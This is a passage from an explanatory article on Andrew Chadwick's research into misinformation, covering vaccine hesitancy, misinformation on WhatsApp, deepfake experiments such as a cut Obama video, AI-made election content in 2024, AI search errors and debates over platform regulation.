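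The study's main limitation, which Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measured intentions at a single moment. It also did not test whether encouragement from friends changes anyone's mind. In *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment during the 2021 vaccination campaign in which they showed people corrections of common misconceptions, endorsed by a group of medical experts. They found no increase in vaccination or in intention to get vaccinated, though a similar experiment in Italy had produced a different result. Friends may persuade people whom experts cannot, but the OCEANS survey cannot show whether they do.

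In June 2021, in *Why Covid-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Should Fall as More People Get the Jab*, Chadwick suggested that new social norms were spreading and reducing hesitancy. Scimex's *How did attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines change over time?* reports that, in surveys of more than a million British adults, hesitancy fell from a peak of 8% in early 2021 to 1.1% a year later. People who had worried about side effects or effectiveness were more likely to stop being hesitant than those who distrusted vaccines in general. This is consistent with Chadwick's account, but also with the simpler explanation that growing evidence about the vaccines reassured people.

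The article won the American Political Science Association's Paul Lazarsfeld award in 2022 for the best paper in political communication, and the team gave the prize money to a vaccine charity appeal, as Chadwick (2021) notes in *Online Social Endorsement and Covid-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in the UK*. According to his Loughborough profile, the article also informed part of the government's response to vaccine disinformation, but the profile gives no details.

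### The Everyday Misinformation Project

The researchers could collect public posts on Twitter and contact the people who wrote them. This is not possible on WhatsApp, which about three-quarters of people in Britain use regularly. WhatsApp encrypts messages and has no public archive, so outsiders cannot search for false claims and automatic systems cannot remove them. Forwarded messages often don't show who first posted them. Users are therefore the main check on falsehoods, and asking them is one of the few ways to find out what happens there.

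The Everyday Misinformation Project began with nine months of fieldwork by Chadwick, Vaccari and Natalie-Anne Hall, based on in-depth interviews with 102 people in London, the East Midlands and the North East. The team recruited participants through the polling company Opinium, and they roughly reflected the diversity of the population, according to Loughborough University's *Covid Vaccines and Online Personal Messaging*. The team later added a second round of 80 interviews, media diaries and national surveys. In *The trustworthiness of peers and public discourse*, Brendan Lawson, Chadwick and colleagues used both rounds of interviews to study how people decide whether to trust numbers in messages.

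The main finding from the first interviews is that people avoid conflict. In *What explains the spread of misinformation in online personal messaging networks?*, Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall describe this as a particularly powerful norm on messaging apps, where a false claim usually comes from a relative, friend or colleague. People often leave the claim unchallenged because correcting it may start an argument with someone they will see again. The interviews show how people explain their silence but cannot measure how common it is.

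By contrast, Neta Kligler-Vilenchik found that mixing everyday chat with political talk on these apps can give people the confidence to speak up. Both findings may be right for different groups, since a chat between friends who enjoy arguing about politics is very different from one a family uses to plan a birthday.

In another article, Chadwick, Hall and Vaccari asked whether "group rules" could reduce misinformation in these chats. Rules might help by letting a member point to something everyone had accepted, which is less awkward than questioning a relative's judgement. To find out how much rules help, researchers would need to compare similar groups with and without them.

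WhatsApp has tried a technical solution, tagging some messages as "forwarded" or "forwarded many times". The tags show how a message has travelled, but users have to work out for themselves that this might be a reason for caution. Many of the people interviewed for the Online Civic Culture Centre's *Beyond Quick Fixes* (2023) did not make that connection. Lawson told Opinium that some participants took the tags as a sign that a message was popular and therefore important. He warned that the tags could be having the opposite of their intended effect on these users, but said the sample was too small to support claims about the general population.

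The team therefore surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in September 2023 about how they understood the tags, and published the results in the Online Civic Culture Centre's *Misinformation on personal messaging* (2024). The researchers took the findings as further evidence that messaging companies need to do more. They recommended warnings that make people stop and think, and publicity about what the warnings mean. They also wanted companies to combine these features with efforts to help people challenge misinformation together. Finding out whether a better tag would change what people share would require an experiment.

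### False news with a BBC logo

In 2018 a video spread on WhatsApp in which an actor playing a BBC newsreader reported the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. A company had made the film to see how its clients would react to a disaster, and had labelled it as fiction, but the copies on WhatsApp lacked the label. The BBC had to issue a clarification, and the clip spread again four years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

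In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues use the term "deceptive source misattribution" for passing off false information as the work of a reputable source. It works because people rarely have time to check every claim, so they judge a message partly by its apparent source. This is usually sensible, since a BBC report is more likely to be true than an anonymous message. But anyone can copy the BBC's logo to give a false message the trust that the BBC has earned by checking its stories.

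To measure the effect, the researchers showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a realistic mock-up message in May and June 2023. Each message was either true or false and was about climate change or new voter identification laws. Half of the versions carried a BBC News logo and link, and the others named no source. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could attribute any overall difference in responses to the logo. They could not draw such causal conclusions from their surveys on tabloids and dual screening.

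The BBC logo made messages more believable by 0.25 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It also made people more likely to stay silent and less likely to ask the sender for more information. The researchers found no clear effect on whether people would share the message or check it. The effects were small, and the logo explained 1% or less of the variation in each response.

More worryingly, people responded to false messages with the BBC logo in much the same way as to true messages, and the researchers could not detect a statistical difference. They had expected the logo to help false messages more than true ones, but overall it raised trust in both similarly.

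One reason may be that the messages were hard to tell apart. The false climate message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true one gave a drop of 0.1 to 0.2°C. Few people could tell which was right without looking it up. The setting was also artificial. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds and then say what they would do, and the researchers did not observe them in real chats.

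Earlier experiments on the effect of naming a source gave mixed results. Kevin Munger and colleagues found that people in Colombia and Mexico were more likely to believe and share false stories on WhatsApp when the message linked to the outlet that had published them. Nicholas Dias and colleagues found that making publishers more visible on a Facebook feed did not change how plausible people found headlines. In Hong Kong, Stephanie Jean Tsang found that naming a source for a story about the 2019 protests had no effect overall but did affect government supporters when the source was an opposition newspaper. The BBC is a special case because people across British politics use it, and 61% of the public trusted it in 2023. A forger who used the name of a more partisan outlet might persuade its supporters but put off everyone else.

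## What has Chadwick found and argued about deepfakes, AI and online harm?

Deepfakes use AI to make a person appear to say or do something they did not. The name comes from "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique. A common method in the late 2010s made two neural networks compete, so that each improved by learning from the other's output. Politicians were easy targets because so much footage of them is free online.

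In early 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick published an experiment on political deepfakes in the journal *Social Media + Society*. When they wrote it, they knew of no academic research on how deepfakes affect viewers.

### The Obama experiment

In April 2018, WhatsApp users in India shared a video that seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a child from a street. It came from a Pakistani public education film, but someone had cut the ending, in which one of the men gets off the motorbike and holds up a sign to tell viewers to look after their children. At least nine innocent people died in the eight weeks of mob violence that followed.

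The same month, BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama that viewers also needed to watch to the end to understand. Obama appears to call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit", and then a split screen shows the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. Vaccari and Chadwick cut this video in the same way and tested its effect on viewers who did not see the explanation.

They showed each of 2,005 people one of three versions, chosen at random. The sample resembled the adult British population in age, gender and education. Afterwards they asked, "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" They counted a "yes" as a sign that the video had deceived the viewer, and "I don't know" as a sign of uncertainty.

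| Version | Viewers | Answered "yes" | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, insult only | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no explanation | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full 70 seconds, with explanation | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The researchers had expected the two cut versions to deceive more people than the full video. They found no significant difference in deception, but the cut versions left significantly more people unsure.

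In *New article*, a summary on his website, Chadwick (2020) writes that the deceptive versions "did not directly mislead respondents". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that they misled no more people than the full video did. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment can't show how many would have answered "yes" without seeing one. Oddly, 16.9% of the people who had watched Peele do the voice still said "yes". Some may have assumed that Obama had insulted Trump in private, since the question asked whether he had "ever" done so. The researchers acknowledge that "ever" may also have increased the number of "I don't know" answers, though it should have done so equally in all three groups. They also note that a subtler fake might have deceived more people, because Obama is known for his composure.

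Next they tested whether uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media, which they measured before and after the video. Seeing a cut version raised the chance of being unsure by 8.5 percentage points. People who were unsure reported about a sixth of a step less trust than the others on a four-step scale, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier trust. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect effect on trust of 0.015 of a step, which is statistically significant but tiny.

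The experiment shows fairly clearly that a deepfake can make people unsure, but the evidence that this uncertainty reduces their trust is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but could not randomly assign uncertainty, so something else about the unsure people may explain their lower trust. They did check that trust beforehand was unrelated to uncertainty. They also found no direct effect of the cut videos on trust. The direct and indirect estimates add up to a difference of about 0.01 of a step, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

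### Why uncertainty matters

Vaccari and Chadwick focused on uncertainty partly because some propagandists try to create it. They quote the writer Peter Pomerantsev, who described Russian operations as an attempt to "trash the information space" until people give up looking for the truth. Dishonest politicians also benefit when the public doubts everything, because they can answer accusations of lying by claiming that nothing can be proved.

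They extended the argument in a *Washington Post* article in May 2020, now online as Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. They warned of an "attitudinal spiral" in which fabricated content creates uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then to cynicism. Cynical people then take less care over what they share, which puts more bad content online. Their experiment covered only the first two steps, at one point in time and with one video. In the journal article, they also considered that doubt might instead turn into healthy scepticism and lead people to check where information comes from.

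The *Post*'s staff changed the headline just before publication without asking the authors. Chadwick told his readers to ignore it because it "somewhat misrepresents" the findings. If it was the headline now on the Good Authority copy, it misrepresented them by referring to "all news media", when the researchers had asked only about news on social media.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger later compared deepfakes with other kinds of false information, which the Obama experiment had not done. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, they made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. People found these about as credible as false information in text or audio. Lucas's university, WashU, reported in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* that the deepfakes could still convince Americans of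 scandals that never occurred.

In a second task, people often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. This supports Vaccari and Chadwick's concern about doubt but suggests the doubt is selective. People may use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss evidence they dislike while still believing the rest. Informing people about deepfakes, or prompting them to think about accuracy, helped only sometimes.

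### The "deepfake elections" of 2024

More than 40 countries held elections in 2024, and some commentators predicted that deepfake videos would decide them. That December, Chadwick reviewed what had happened with Nick Jennings, Loughborough's vice-chancellor and a former government chief scientific adviser for national security. In *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, Chadwick and Jennings (2024) call the predictions part of a "hype cycle", in which people at first overestimate the good or harm a new technology will do, and evidence later corrects their expectations.

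Chadwick explains in *New Op-Ed* that they wanted to get past the fatalism and sense of powerlessness that such cycles promote. He had reason to think that alarm could itself do damage. In 2022 he, Andrew Ross and Vaccari had published a study of how news about the impact of Russian disinformation can affect people's trust in election results.

Chadwick and Jennings also reject the opposite reaction, "nothing to see here", which became fashionable when the British election passed without an obvious deepfake crisis. During the campaign's final weekend, journalists at Australia's ABC News exposed a coordinated foreign operation on Facebook that used AI-made images, including some of asylum seekers massing on the British coast. Meta removed the material. Two days after the vote, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a Kremlin-backed network of fake news sites had targeted the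 British, French and American campaigns. Some of the sites had used AI to copy, translate and slant articles from mainstream outlets.

A phone call using a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice disrupted the New Hampshire primary, and convincing fake audio clips of London mayor Sadiq Khan and Labour politician Wes Streeting circulated during their campaigns. Deepfake video was largely absent from the influence operations. Chadwick and Jennings conclude that AI-made text, still images and audio "could actually prove more consequential".

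Chadwick and Jennings's examples show that people used these forms in 2024, but not how many voters they influenced. Two of the other cases are also weak evidence about AI, because Chadwick and Jennings do not say that AI produced the posts. In one, the German broadcaster ARD found racist accounts on X aimed at the British election. In the other, the campaign group Global Witness found automated accounts whose posts drew 150 million views.

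Chadwick and Jennings are more optimistic about regulation in the article. Most of the fake images had an obvious digital-paint look, which they credit to limits that AI companies had placed on their products under pressure from fact-checkers, citizens and regulators. Major technology companies had also signed an AI Elections Accord in February 2024. Chadwick and Jennings admit that companies applied the limits unevenly, citing Grok, the AI on X, as an example. Their explanation is plausible, but some propagandists may not have needed realism, since they also say that unrealistic images can stir strong emotions.

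Chadwick and Jennings write that "we're not as susceptible as we once were". They point to Cabinet Office guidance for candidates, a new government unit for election security and a Channel 4 documentary on deepfakes. These are signs of greater awareness, but they don't measure whether people had become harder to fool. Chadwick and Jennings also describe useful applications of AI, including a chatbot that helped candidates follow privacy and spending rules, and tools that assist human fact-checkers.

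### The government roundtable

In March 2024, before the British election, Chadwick joined 13 other people at a government roundtable on deepfakes. Officials wanted to know whether deepfakes affect how people vote, and how far media literacy could reduce any effect. *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes on the meeting, gives the participants' combined views and does not attribute any remarks to Chadwick.

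The participants saw no clear evidence that deepfakes were then common in Britain or seriously threatened the integrity of elections. They also found no clear evidence that false information in general has much effect on how people vote, partly because the causes of a vote are hard to establish. They considered media literacy useful, and agreed that familiar checks on a message's source, content, plausibility and purpose also work for AI-made material. But they asked how much responsibility should fall on citizens, and how much on governments and the companies that provide content. One study they discussed found that fact-checks corrected people's beliefs, but only temporarily.

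The notes cite three works that Chadwick co-wrote. They use one of these, the Obama experiment, to support the claim that "public awareness of deepfakes" can cause uncertainty and a lack of trust in institutions, especially the media and government. This claim goes beyond what the study found, because Vaccari and Chadwick tested the effect of watching a deepfake, not of knowing that deepfakes exist, and did not measure trust in government.

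### Deepfakes and AI search since 2024

Chadwick and Jennings described deepfake videos as difficult to produce "for now at least". By late 2026 this was no longer reassuring. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and the vote was cancelled. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance on social media. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, predicted that a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes", but Connolly won, which shows that even a blatant fake may not decide an election.

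AI-made falsehoods have become common. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), they make up nearly a quarter of what the British charity fact-checks. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so the figure does not measure AI's share of the false information people see.

For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content, including videos, from January 2025 to March 2026. People in Britain had seen this content tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 46 pieces had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial scams or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. These judgments assess risk in a selected sample and don't measure actual harm, but they fit Chadwick and Jennings's view that AI's effects are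 real and uneven. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *Not Just Fake News* (2026) likewise concludes that the effects of deepfakes have been more complicated than many experts expected, and that their political uses go far beyond disinformation.

Chadwick has also criticised AI that spreads falsehoods without anyone asking it to deceive. In September 2025, Google's AI summaries included the false claim that the footballer Declan Rice had donated $14 million to house homeless families in east London. A dubious website had invented the story, including a fictitious councillor, and a post about it on an Arsenal fan page had drawn 141,000 reactions. Full Fact's *Baseless claim that Declan Rice donated millions to Tower Hamlets Council* (2025) confirms that the council called the story "fake news".

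In Big Issue's *Google's AI says Declan Rice donated £14m to house homeless families*, Chadwick called the error "remarkable" because it was a plain mistake about a large sum and a famous person. He said that AI often struggles with subtlety and context, but that this story required neither. He also anticipated the defence that users can follow the links beside a summary, citing "emerging evidence" that people click these links less and rely more on the summary alone. He thought this was even more likely on phones. If so, readers may never see that the source is an obscure website, and may trust the story as they usually trust Google.

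### Should platforms have to remove harmful content?

Chadwick's public positions on technology companies have often concerned what outsiders can find out about them. In April 2018, Chadwick and 27 other researchers signed an article complaining that Facebook had acted too late and was hurting genuine research.

A year later, the British government set out plans for regulating platforms in its *Online Harms White Paper*. Emma Goodman of the LSE's media policy blog summarised the main idea as a legal "duty of care" towards users, which an independent regulator would enforce through codes of conduct, heavy fines and possibly personal liability for managers. Chadwick responded that month with an article, which he announced in *The Online Harms White Paper: Tensions and Omissions* (2019).

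Free-expression groups objected strongly. Index on Censorship thought a duty of care covering harms as broad as disinformation posed a serious risk to media freedom. Open Rights Group complained in *The DCMS Online Harms Strategy must 'design in' fundamental rights* that the government had not explained how it would avoid harming free expression. ARTICLE 19 objected in *UK* that ministers were focusing on content when they should also tackle the market power of the largest companies.

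In 2019 Chadwick became an unpaid adviser to Clean Up the Internet, which campaigns for more civility and less abuse, fraud and misinformation online. Vaccari is also on its advisory board. Stephen Kinsella, a competition lawyer, founded the group, and the Laura Kinsella Foundation funds it. The group's lead consultant, David Babbs, was the founding executive director of 38 Degrees, the campaign group that Chadwick and Dennis had studied.

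The group first campaigned against the abuse of anonymity on social media. It proposed optional user verification and more power for users to limit contact with unverified accounts, but rejected a ban on anonymity. Chadwick's advisory role does not show that he agrees with all of the group's policies.

From 2020 to 2022 Chadwick also sat on the government's Counter-Disinformation Policy Forum, according to Loughborough University. He served on a government research group on digital markets and has given unpaid advice to the Cabinet Office.

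Chadwick set out his clearest position on regulation in *COVID misinformation is a health risk*, published in The Conversation in January 2022. He was responding to a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report recommended that the law should not force companies to remove content that is legal but harmful, and that companies should instead adjust their algorithms so that misinformation would not spread widely. Chadwick welcomed other parts of the report, including its support for fact-checkers and attention to private messaging, but thought this recommendation "too limited".

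Chadwick's main objection to relying on companies to adjust their algorithms was that nobody outside the companies could check whether they had done it. The algorithms are commercial secrets, and the companies' advertising business depends on controlling them. Adjusting an algorithm also does nothing about messages on WhatsApp. He argued that removal is clearer and easier to hold companies to. Regulators, civil society groups and fact-checkers can identify a harmful claim, explain in public why it should be removed, and see whether the company has acted. Early removal can also stop a claim before it moves to WhatsApp.

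The Royal Society argued that the gentler approach would confine misinformation to small groups and avoid a backlash from people who already distrust science. Chadwick asked how small a group would have to be for the policy to count as a success. He also pointed out that many people who come across vaccine misinformation are looking for reassurance and are not committed opponents of vaccines. Removal makes them less likely to find something harmful instead. This answers the argument about small groups better than the one about backlash, because protecting undecided people does not prevent a backlash among others.

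Removal also raises the question of who decides what is false. Digital Freedom Fund's *Disinformation in the Times of COVID* objects that more than 24 jurisdictions had passed vague laws against alleged misinformation, in effect letting the state decide what is true. Some authorities then used public health as an excuse to suppress criticism. Chadwick was not proposing to prosecute anyone, and he insisted on making the case for removal in public, which offers some protection against secret censorship. But he did not say how someone could appeal or what should happen when scientific advice changes, as it did during the pandemic, and a removal policy would need to address both.

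In an October 2024 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Campaigns*, a minister said that the Online Safety Act, which followed the White Paper, covers deepfakes that are illegal or harmful to children. The largest services must also remove deepfakes that their own terms prohibit, but the Act imposes no general duty to remove harmful content.

The government has since declined to go further and ban AI deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that ministers did so because there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something. Vaccari and Chadwick anticipated part of this difficulty in 2020, warning that people making deepfakes would use the data behind detection tools to produce better fakes.
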